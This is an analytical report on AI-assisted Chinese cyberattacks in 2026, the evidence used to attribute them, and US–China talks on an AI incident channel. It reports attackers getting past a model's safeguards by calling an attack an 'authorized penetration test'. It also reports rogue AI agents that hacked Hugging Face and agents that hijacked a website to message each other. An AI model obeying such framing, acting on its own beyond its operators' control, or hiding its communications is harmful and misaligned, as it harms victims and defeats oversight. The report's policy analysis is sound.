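Bloomberg doesn't explain what TeamT5 counts as an attack, and the definition matters more once hackers use agents. In the Zhuhai session, the agent probed about 40 systems and scanned more than 50 others without breaching any. A firm would record about 90 attacks if it counts every system probed or scanned, one if it counts campaigns, and none if it counts break-ins. AI could therefore double the number of attempts without increasing the number of victims.

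The number of attacks a firm records also depends on how much it can see. The total is roughly the number of groups the firm tracks, times the average number of attacks per group, times the share of those attacks it detects. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways recorded attacks could rise from 50 to 100.

| Invented example | Groups tracked | Attacks per group | Share detected | Attacks recorded |
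|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 25% | 50 |
| Wider detection | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| More groups tracked | 40 | 10 | 25% | 100 |
| Real rise | 20 | 20 | 25% | 100 |

The hackers become more active only in the last row. The total also doubles if all three quantities rise by 26 percent, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. In that case, each group is only about a quarter more active.

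TeamT5 may well see more of the hackers' activity than it used to. It sells managed detection, in which its staff watch customers' networks for intruders, according to iThome's product listing *TeamT5 資安事件應變處理服務(Incident Response, IR)*. Every new customer gives it another network where it can notice attacks. Analysts also keep finding new groups. Security firms publicly described 119 in 2025, 42 of them for the first time, according to the Chinese security company NSFOCUS. Bloomberg doesn't say whether TeamT5 corrected for these effects.

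TeamT5 learned about the hackers' use of AI by obtaining their scripts and logs, which can also reveal attacks that the victims never noticed. These files may therefore both show that a group uses AI and increase the number of attacks TeamT5 knows about, even if the group is no more active than before.

A real increase could also have causes other than AI. Intelligence agencies may have ordered more operations, or suppliers like the startup that CyCraft found may have sold better tools to more groups. The busiest groups may also have been the first to adopt AI because they had so much to do.

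### What other counts show

Taiwan had already reported in January 2025 that Chinese attacks had doubled, according to *Cyber menu 2025*, a report by Estonia's state cybersecurity agency, RIA. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it internationally famous, that same month. Growth then slowed. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites figures from Taiwan's National Security Bureau of 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, an increase of about 10 percent. But most of these attempts are presumably automated probes, so a doubling of the few carefully planned attacks would hardly change the total.

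S2W, a South Korean security company, has the most relevant count for 2026. Its *State-Sponsored APT Threat Landscape in H1 2026* (2026) lists 33 reported cases linked to Chinese state-backed groups between January and June, down from 40 in the previous six months. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat," is the industry's term for a skilled group, usually state-backed, that stays in a victim's systems for a long time.) The drop could easily be chance, since two counts of this size typically differ by eight or nine even when nothing has changed. But if the number of cases had doubled, S2W should have found about 80.

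Park (2026) writes in *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5% in 1st half* that the Chinese groups were moving to stealthier, long-term espionage "rather than scaling back." That is possible, but fewer detected cases could equally mean fewer attacks, and S2W's summary doesn't attribute the decline to stealth. A single case can also cover many attacks. The ARTEX campaign, which had more than 200 targets, might count as one case.

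A report by the Slovak security company ESET (2026) covers April to September 2026. ESET found hacking groups using AI to write malware and build decoy websites, but it did not see AI "substantially reshaping" state hacking, and it still saw people typing commands by hand. The company relies mainly on data that its security software sends back from customers' computers, and it admits that it can't tell whether some operations were more automated than they looked. Its report also ends before the ARTEX campaign began.

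The figures for 2025 vary widely. *State-sponsored threats*, from Talos, the research arm of the American network equipment maker Cisco, reports that Talos' investigations of China-linked activity rose by nearly 75 percent. NSFOCUS's *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) counted 308 incidents worldwide, only 4 percent more than the year before, but this includes groups from every country. CrowdStrike attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies in the year to March 2026 to China-linked hackers, according to SOFX's *China-Linked Hackers Driving Over 58% of State-Sponsored Tech Attacks* (2026). That share doesn't show whether China-linked attacks increased, since it could also grow if other countries' hackers did less.

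TeamT5 specializes in the Asia-Pacific, so its figure could be right for the groups it follows even if Chinese hacking overall grew little. The other counts don't support extending the doubling to Chinese state hacking in general. S2W and ESET also sell threat intelligence and would benefit from alarming numbers, which makes their more modest findings somewhat more credible.

TeamT5 could largely settle whether AI caused the increase by publishing monthly attack counts for a fixed set of groups and monitored networks, and the month each group started using AI. If AI was the cause, each group's attacks should rise after it adopts AI, and by more than those of groups that haven't. Outside researchers could attempt something similar with public records. The Internet Society describes a prizewinning 2025 study that combined technical reports, records of known groups and news articles to trace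 a decade of such hacking from 2014. But public records leave out what firms share only with paying customers, which may include TeamT5's logs.

### How investigators identify a model

Identifying the model behind an attack usually requires evidence from the hacker's side. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that programs such as Claude Code and Codex leave logs of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. A script that contacts a model over the internet has to include the service's address and usually names the model. The company that hosts the model also has account records, which can show each request and when it arrived.

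Some of these traces are more reliable than others. A script shows that someone prepared to use a model, but not that they used it. A model name in a settings file may be wrong if an intermediary passes the requests to a different model. The Zhuhai operator apparently worried about this, since he used Claude Code partly to check which model was answering. The hosting company knows which of its models replied, but it may not know who was asking, especially if the hacker used a stolen key.

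Defenders can learn much less from a victim's network, because the model normally runs somewhere else. They see logins, commands and malicious files, which a person or another model could also have produced. In July 2026, for example, attackers ran up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Lee, they got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an "authorized penetration test." The Israeli security firm Dream reconstructed all this but could not determine which model the attackers had used.

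Network traffic can even point to the wrong model. Taiwan's computer emergency center, TWCERT/CC, describes malware that the Chinese group Lotus Blossom spread through hijacked updates to Notepad++, a text editor. The malware contacted its operators through web addresses that imitated the format of DeepSeek's, so its messages would pass for ordinary AI use. A defender who looked only at that format might have concluded DeepSeek was involved.

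The malicious code itself usually doesn't reveal which AI model was used, either. The Romanian security company Bitdefender examined seven remote access tools, programs for controlling someone else's computer, made by a group it calls SilkParasite. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company found leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which are typical of AI-written code. Two of the tools also shared a design despite being written in different programming languages, as if someone had given an AI the same specification twice. Bitdefender concedes that this similarity isn't conclusive, and it doesn't identify a model.

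TeamT5's logs are therefore the right kind of evidence for linking DeepSeek to particular groups. They don't show how popular it is with hackers, because American companies publish reports on the abuse of their own models, while the known DeepSeek cases were mostly exposed by hackers' mistakes. If a hacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could settle the question by matching the times in his logs with its account records, but if he ran a downloaded copy, investigators would need his machine or a copy of its files.

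### From a Chinese speaker to the Chinese state

Anyone can use DeepSeek, so knowing that a hacker used it does little to identify him. The first clue to a hacker's identity is often language. Cisco Talos judged "with medium confidence" that one criminal speaks French, because he wrote his working notes in French and told the AI in his instructions that he dictated in French. Talos did not conclude that he was French or that he worked for France.

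Notes in Chinese also don't help to distinguish a freelancer in China from an intelligence officer, because both are equally likely to write in Chinese.

Analysts also ask whose interests an attack serves. ESET thinks Chinese hacking groups have probably been helping the police fight organized fraud, partly because hackers targeted hotels in Palau, which fraud gangs increasingly use as a base. This reasoning can also fail. VULONE's operator chose some targets that would obviously interest Chinese spies, but VULONE suggests he wanted money. He may also have hoped to sell what he found to a government, which would make it harder to classify him as a criminal or a spy.

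The table orders the main cases roughly by the strength of their reported connection to the Chinese state. Analysts often rate their confidence as low, medium or high, but these terms do not correspond to fixed percentages, and firms may use them differently.

| Case | Who the analysts think was responsible | Confidence or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuhai operator | An independent hacker | Unit 42 calls him an opportunist |
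| Attacks on 66 organizations | An operator probably after money | VULONE found no sign of state sponsorship |
| Thai finance ministry | Someone who speaks Chinese or knows it well | Low to medium confidence, and only about the language |
| 13 Hong Kong servers | Hackers possibly based in China | Hunt.io names no group |
| SilkParasite | A group with some connection to China | Medium confidence |
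| Startup found by CyCraft | A private supplier with at least four hacking groups as customers | One customer's activity overlaps with Mustang Panda's |
| Groups using DeepSeek and Claude Code in Bloomberg's story | State-affiliated groups | TeamT5's judgment, with no confidence level in the article |
| ARTEX campaign | A Chinese state group | CrowdStrike names the group, without confirmation from governments or victims |
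| Claude Code attacks of 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | High confidence |

The last entry is Anthropic's own assessment, as the blog AI Shield Daily (2026) reports it. Anthropic's high confidence deserves more weight than that of a company that only read someone else's report, because Anthropic had ten days of account data, but outsiders can't check either company's assessment.

Some claims about who was behind the attacks became stronger as others repeated them. Hunt.io called the people behind the 13 Hong Kong servers "suspected Chinese operators." *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) called them simply "Chinese actors." The American security company Deepwatch attributed what appears to be the same campaign "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators," an odd phrase because "suspected" implies doubt. By contrast,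 Infosecurity Magazine introduced the Zhuhai operator as a "Chinese-speaking threat actor," although its headline called him a Chinese hacker.

Security firms have a commercial reason to attribute attacks to foreign governments. Such attacks attract more attention than those by lone opportunists and are more useful in selling protection to governments. Still, Unit 42 and VULONE both published cases in which they found no state behind the hacker.

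Proof of state involvement usually comes from records of who paid for the work. The Justice Department's case against the QTFY group, which doesn't depend on AI, gives an example of such evidence. According to Lee, QTFY worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. For the startup that CyCraft found, a contract or payment linking its customer to a ministry would be much stronger evidence than an overlap with Mustang Panda's activity.

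### Whether agents hide their operators

Kang Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued in September 2026 that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. One reason he gives is that Anthropic and OpenAI watch for hackers on their services and publish what they find, while the companies behind Chinese models don't report such abuse. A group that moves from Claude to DeepSeek therefore escapes monitoring that might have exposed it.

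The Zhuhai case both supports and weakens this argument. OpenAI flagged an account that it linked to the operator, and DeepSeek isn't known to have done anything similar, but the operator's own DeepSeek agent exposed far more about him. Agents record what they do and why, so an investigator may learn more from their logs than from an ordinary hacker's computer, as CrowdStrike did from the ARTEX transcripts.

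These cases can't show that agents usually expose their operators, because careful groups that run downloaded models may never be discovered. Lee's argument is strongest for such groups. But they would still need servers and internet addresses to reach their victims, and investigators have long used these to link attacks.

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, points to another way AI could hinder attribution. Analysts often recognize a group by the code it reuses, and AI makes it easy to write new code. SilkParasite's seven tools use several programming languages and different ways of communicating with their operators, and the group regularly changes its servers and encryption keys. Bitdefender still traced all seven tools to one group. Uren argues that exposure will disrupt such a group less than it used to, because the group can quickly write replacements.

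Punishment was slow even before hackers had AI agents. Lee presents QTFY's scanning system as human engineering, built years before anyone thought of giving the work to AI. He says the group operated from May 2018 to June 2026, and the Justice Department did not seize its domains until August 2026. American police could not arrest someone in China even if they were certain who he was, whether or not he had used AI.

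## Whether the hacking reports shaped the agenda of the talks

Because Washington can't arrest the hackers, one of its few options is to raise the matter with Beijing. The two governments were already preparing talks on AI when Bloomberg published its DeepSeek story in late August. Within two weeks, Reuters and the Japanese news organization Nikkei reported that Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks. The plan for talks was more than three months old by then and had grown out of concern about an American model, so the DeepSeek findings may not have put the subject on the agenda.

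### From the Beijing summit to September

The previous official AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little beyond a later agreement between President Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart says that Beijing often sent foreign ministry staff who lacked technical knowledge, and that it used the meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article republished by ChinaTechNews, gives the less one-sided explanation that the Americans wanted to focus on technical matters while the Chinese preferred to discuss AI in broader terms.

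Interest in talks revived after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026. Its hacking ability alarmed officials in both countries, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported on May 6 that the two governments were considering talks (Domino Theory, *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*). Days before Trump left for Beijing, American officials told reporters they would explore a new channel for regular discussions of AI. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026) connects this plan with Anthropic's announcement that Mythos could pose a cyber risk worldwide. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also raised the possibility that the model had led the two sides to resume talks.

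After meeting Xi in Beijing on May 14, Trump told reporters they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails," but when asked which guardrails, he said only that they were the standard ones. Bessent said more specifically that the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article from July. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to hold talks but described their purpose much more loosely, as making AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization."

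The eight weeks passed without a meeting. In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to the United States on September 24. Four of them said Bessent would lead the American side. Officials had not settled the agenda, but Reuters listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers that both governments were considering. That report came a month before Bloomberg's story.

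On September 4, Reuters reported that the US and China were preparing a mid-September dialogue, which would be the first official meeting devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. The administration's response changed as Reuters updated the article. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), which seems to be the earliest version, quotes a Treasury spokesperson as saying the two sides "may meet in October." In another version, Chen quotes the Treasury as saying that no meeting was planned. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* carried a third version, in which a White House official said, "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in ..."

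The White House was right that there would be no separate AI meeting. American officials had hoped to hold at least one before Xi's visit, but after many delays, AI was one of several subjects when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 19 and 20. Reuters' sources may have accurately described a plan that later fell through. They had warned that the agenda and participants could still change.

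### What each side wanted

Reuters' account of the American aims relies mostly on one anonymous source. According to this person, Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to help prevent such attacks. It wanted to complain about distillation, and it worried that a future Chinese model would be as good at hacking as Mythos.

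On September 6, Nikkei reported that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list for the September 24 summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Nikkei also relied on unnamed sources, and its report was about the summit, not the separate dialogue that Reuters had reported.

Neither account explains how companies would police themselves. Presumably each company would look for attacks on its own service, close the accounts involved and warn companies in the other country. A voluntary arrangement suited the administration, which that same week was urging the G20 group of large economies not to write rules for AI. China signed the resulting principles, so there was little sign that either government wanted binding international rules.

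Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed more specifically that the two countries monitor AI agents in real time and build a joint framework for heading off attacks. The Next Web describes this as his own initiative. But Mundie also co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI between the two countries, and according to Chen he was sounding out Chinese contacts about the American government's proposals. Those contacts may have had trouble telling his ideas from the administration's.

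Press accounts don't specify who would do the monitoring. Monitoring by the companies that host the models would have covered the Zhuhai hacker but not a group running its own copy of DeepSeek. A host can also miss things. OpenAI, for example, failed for some time to notice what its own agents were doing.

Nikkei reported that Beijing wanted to use the summit to reopen discussion of American export controls on advanced chips. China had often made easier access to chips a condition for discussing AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, thought Beijing saw America's desire for talks as a chance to win concessions.

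Other evidence suggests that chips had become less urgent. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chips were absent from the May summit partly because China was making progress toward supplying itself. An adviser to the Chinese government said in September that Beijing might no longer need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese companies had released so many impressive models since April. When Reuters reported analysts' descriptions of Beijing's priorities in July, it listed Mythos, American plans for controlling the release of future models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, but not chips.

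Beijing was also worried about cyberattacks, but from American models. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote in an essay published on September 13 that "certain countries" could use American AI to mass-produce cyber weapons. American delegates thought the Chinese were underestimating other dangers. At a meeting with senior Chinese officials, they warned against relying on the Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. The firewall does little to stop someone inside China from using an AI agent against Chinese systems, as the Zhuhai hacker did.

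On September 16, Bessent told Axios in a statement that Washington was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and the "bifurcation of our two systems," meaning a split into separate American and Chinese technologies (Curi and Caputo 2026). He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. He did not specify the risks. Criminals and runaway AI agents threaten both countries, but Chinese state hacking of American targets isn't a shared risk in the same sense.

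### The evidence for a link

In these accounts, neither the reporters nor the officials they quote link the agenda to the DeepSeek findings. Reuters' September article and The Next Web's summary of Nikkei's report do not mention DeepSeek or Chinese hackers. Reuters' July article mentions DeepSeek only in reporting that Washington had held off on adding the company to a trade blacklist to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing.

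Bessent's reference to open-weight models is the closest any of these officials came to the subject of Bloomberg's story, but the DeepSeek findings aren't needed to explain it. Beijing was already concerned in July about American restrictions on such models. Bessent had also announced in May that his aim for the talks was to keep powerful AI from non-state actors, and open-weight models are an obvious subject for talks with that aim.

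Reuters' source named other concerns, including the fear of a Chinese model like Mythos and the complaint about distillation. The reporter adds that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face, and that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it to exchange messages. Reuters presents these incidents as reasons for urgency, but doesn't report its source saying that they determined the agenda.

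The Next Web makes the stronger claim that the countries announced the talks in July without an agenda and had an agenda two months later because of the rogue agents. This claim is also unproven, and it gets part of the history wrong. The July news came from anonymous sources, not an announcement, and American officials had already spoken about the risk from Mythos in May. The rogue agents probably made an existing concern more pressing.

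The best argument that DeepSeek influenced the agenda is the timing, but there was so much news about AI and hacking in the summer of 2026 that close timing was almost unavoidable. Reuters published its account of the agenda 11 days after Bloomberg's story, and Nikkei's report came two days later.

| Date | News |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI's models turned out to be responsible |
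| July 30 | Unit 42 published the Zhuhai case |
| August 12 | The Financial Times reported the attack by AI agents on Taiwan's government |
| August 24 | Bloomberg published TeamT5's findings about DeepSeek |
| Late August | OpenAI and outside researchers gave new details of the rogue agents |

These reports were never more than 13 days apart, so any story about the agenda published from mid-July to early September would have appeared less than two weeks after some news about AI and hacking.

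Some of the other events are also more plausible influences. The attack on Taiwan's government fits the phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" better than most of TeamT5's cases, because AI agents ran much of it. The Justice Department's August 26 action against QTFY involved Chinese state hacking of American targets. According to Lee, these included NASA and the Senate, and the group had tried unsuccessfully to find a way into an American election system as recently as June. American officials knew about that case firsthand. It had little to do with AI, but it would have given them a reason to discuss hacking with China even without the published reports about DeepSeek.

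Lee comes closest to connecting TeamT5's findings with relations between the two governments. He argues that Chinese espionage is bringing AI into the contest between Washington and Beijing, and he considers Bloomberg's story more consequential than the attack on Taiwan because it shows how AI could change who can see an attacker. But he was writing as an analyst, eight days after Bessent's meeting in New York, and his article is not evidence of how officials prepared for the talks.

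The findings may still have had some influence. Officials rarely explain where an agenda item came from, and someone preparing for the talks could easily have read Bloomberg's story. Before TeamT5 spoke to reporters, American intelligence agencies may already have known that Chinese hackers were using DeepSeek, in which case the hacking could have affected the agenda even if the news story did not. A briefing paper that cited the findings would be good evidence of influence, and so would a request that DeepSeek close hackers' accounts. Without such evidence, the timing alone doesn't establish that the findings influenced the agenda.

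### Three kinds of attack

The origin of the agenda matters because "AI-directed cyberattacks" can refer to different problems. If Washington was mainly worried about the groups in TeamT5's logs, the talks would need to change how the Chinese government behaves, whereas a promise by companies to report accidents might be enough if the main worry was runaway agents.

| Kind of attack | Who intends it | Example | What an agreement could include |
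|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers misuse a model | Criminals or freelancers | The Zhuhai operator | Closing accounts, sharing warnings, police cooperation |
| Agents act on their own | Nobody | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Safer testing and quick notice of accidents |
| A state directs an attack | A government | The ARTEX campaign | Limits on targets, and some means of checking |

Both governments could gain from cooperation against freelance hackers. If DeepSeek and OpenAI had shared what they knew about the Zhuhai operator, for example, they might have stopped him sooner, which would have protected Chinese systems too. But this kind of cooperation works only if a company can see what its users do, as Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, points out in connection with GTG-1002.

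With runaway agents there is no hacker to catch or deter, so the company that built or tested them has to contain them and warn others. The main diplomatic danger is that the country they hit will mistake the accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed this problem among the open questions before the summit. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation.

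State hacking is harder to negotiate about, because the government that would have to stop it may be the one that ordered it. Sharing information could even help the hackers, because if Washington told Beijing how it had recognized a Chinese state group, the group could learn what to change. New evidence of such attacks came after the talks. American officials suspect that hackers tied to China used ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

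To limit attacks of this kind, the two governments would have to restrict their own conduct. In May, Chen reported that some analysts favored a commitment to reduce malicious uses of AI, modeled on the US–China cybersecurity agreement of 2015. In that agreement, each government promised not to hack for trade secrets to benefit its own companies. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A promise of human control would limit these attacks much less. Even if it covered hacking by intelligence agencies, it would permit any attack that an officer approved, and the ARTEX campaign already had a human operator supervising its agents.

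TeamT5's cases are hard to classify because the hackers misused a model while working for a state. DeepSeek might close a criminal's account but be unwilling to interfere with an operation its own government supported. The startup that CyCraft discovered is also hard to classify because it was a private supplier that sold tools to several hacking groups. Beijing could have treated it as a criminal business while still benefiting from its work.

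The victim of an attack usually can't tell at first what kind it is. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before anyone established that OpenAI's models were responsible. In February, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had resulted from new AI capabilities or conventional methods. This uncertainty complicates any agreement on reporting accidents, because a government could order an attack and then blame a runaway agent. The other side would need technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, before it could accept that explanation.

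## What the talks produced and whether they can restrain hacking

The most concrete result of the talks was a plan for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents through a notification channel. The channel is meant for emergencies, and the plan includes no promise to hack less. Three weeks after the summit that produced the plan, a Chinese state group began the ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organizations.

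### From New York to Shenzhen

On September 20, Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a way of communicating rather than a treaty. He also told reporters that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and might hold its next meeting in two months (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

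The Chinese side said much less. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, republished by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one short sentence and did not mention Bessent's proposal. Beijing neither accepted nor rejected the proposal that day.

Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Leaving out AI companies was a more important omission for hacking. Before the talks, Washington had reportedly wanted companies in both countries to share information about threats, but Lim and Kok point out that the proposed alert system had no role for the private sector.

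Xi met Trump at the White House on September 24. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control," while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Greer said afterward that the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments." *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) described only a decision to continue the dialogue and discuss an alert mechanism.

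Later on September 26, both governments went further and said they had agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is the firmest result of the talks because both sides reported it. But a working channel would still need officials on duty and a definition of what they must report.

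The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement, whereas Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stressed Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

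Bessent was more specific the next day in a television interview, saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions. He first referred to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation," according to a Reuters article republished by AsiaOne. Copying a ministry's personnel records would not normally count as a major military operation, so the narrower wording would not cover most espionage.

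No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Confirmed by both governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, September 20 | Washington proposed a notification channel, and an AI dialogue now exists | The two sides discussed AI-related issues | They discussed AI and would meet again |
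| Washington, September 24–26 | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | AI should remain under human control | They would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | The countries need joint guardrails, and humans must be involved in major military actions | AI should always remain under human control | Nothing in writing on military AI |

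In the same interview, Bessent said the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their technological lead. He evidently expected more protection from competition than from an agreement. The Reuters article doesn't mention the notification channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the channel would handle an accident

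If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a similar company in China, the victim would have seen an intruder spreading through its servers over a weekend, apparently from the United States. Beijing already accuses the NSA of attacking Chinese networks, so it might well have suspected an American operation and considered retaliating.

A notification channel would let a Chinese official describe the attack to a designated American official and ask whether it was an accident. Washington would then ask American AI companies to check their recent tests. If OpenAI recognized its agents, it could shut them down and list the passwords and access keys they had taken. Washington would then pass the list to Beijing so the victim could cancel the passwords and keys. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that this would require designated contacts,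 a way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies.

Beijing could also have checked the explanation. If OpenAI's logs had matched the victim's record of the attack action by action, Beijing could have been confident about whose agents were responsible. To confirm that nobody had ordered the attack, it would also have needed to see the agents' original instructions and have some reason to believe that nobody had edited them.

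A government can report only what it knows, and waiting to find out what happened would probably cause more delay than the channel itself. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's role became known only four days after the attack was made public. Until then, Washington could have truthfully told Beijing that it knew of no American involvement. A rule requiring companies to check their own tests quickly and report escapes to their government would therefore help more than a faster channel between the two governments.

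The channel also works only if someone answers. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Even after an accident, when such lines are supposed to be most useful, a government may be too angry to talk or may want to settle its own position first.

### Why the channel suits espionage less

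If a Chinese intelligence agency had ordered an attack on an American company, the same procedure would produce a denial, and the denial would carry almost no information. Imagine that American analysts think there is a 70 percent chance that Beijing ordered an attack. If it did, it would deny this 99 percent of the time; if it didn't, it would always deny it. After the denial, the chance that Beijing was responsible is

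(0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 1) ≈ 0.698.

The analysts have learned practically nothing, and by asking, they have told Beijing which intrusion they discovered.

A country also has less reason to admit spying than to admit that its AI agents have escaped. Admitting an escape usually helps the country because it may prevent retaliation, while admitting to spying would embarrass it and force it to end a useful operation. A country caught spying might even use the channel to present the attack as an accident, and its intelligence agency would be unlikely to hand over logs that could disprove this.

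Freelance hackers are easier to restrain through talks, since Beijing has its own reasons to stop them. But the channel, as publicly described, is for incidents that threaten national security, and many attacks by lone hackers would fall below that threshold.

### For and against talking

George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, considered the New York meeting a success because both sides had committed to further talks. He expected substance "only after mutual trust is built," and suggested that later meetings could take up harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation. Sun, by contrast, argues that an alert system doesn't require trust first, only an acknowledgment that both countries are vulnerable.

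Sun's argument is the more convincing of the two. If the governments had to trust each other before agreeing on anything useful, they might wait a long time, especially while accusing each other of hacking. A warning about escaped agents is useful even between rivals. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that a warning mechanism would be easy to achieve but questions whether the two countries would use it effectively.

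One objection is that Beijing sponsors much of the hacking that Washington wants to stop, so Beijing would have to promise to restrain itself. Confidential negotiations could still help if Washington could offer something Beijing valued more than a particular operation. But Beijing would have little reason to give up espionage altogether.

Washington apparently would not agree to stop spying either. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us," and said he thought the Americans did it better, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). A ban on spying was therefore never realistic. At most, the two governments could have put certain targets off limits, such as hospitals or power grids.

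Promises of this kind are also harder to check than limits on missiles, whose silos can be counted from space. Neither country can count the copies of a model that anyone can download, or see what a group does with a copy on its own machines. Inspectors would have to enter the most secret offices of both countries' intelligence services. Without inspections, each side would have to rely on the attacks it detected, and the two sides could dispute who was behind them.

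These objections are strong against a broad promise to stop AI-directed hacking, but much weaker against the notification channel, which can do some good even if both countries keep spying.

### The test of 2015

Barack Obama and Xi made an earlier agreement on hacking in September 2015. They ruled out hacking trade secrets for commercial advantage and agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for disputes about those requests. The agreement thus limited what could be hacked and created a channel much like the one Bessent proposed in 2026.

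It did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles background checks on federal employees. American officials suspected China. But James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same given the chance.

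The main figures come from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected were based in China. Reuters reported at the time that FireEye's count of such break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The agreement can't fully explain the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, the publicity that security companies had given to Chinese hacking, and action by the American government. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions.

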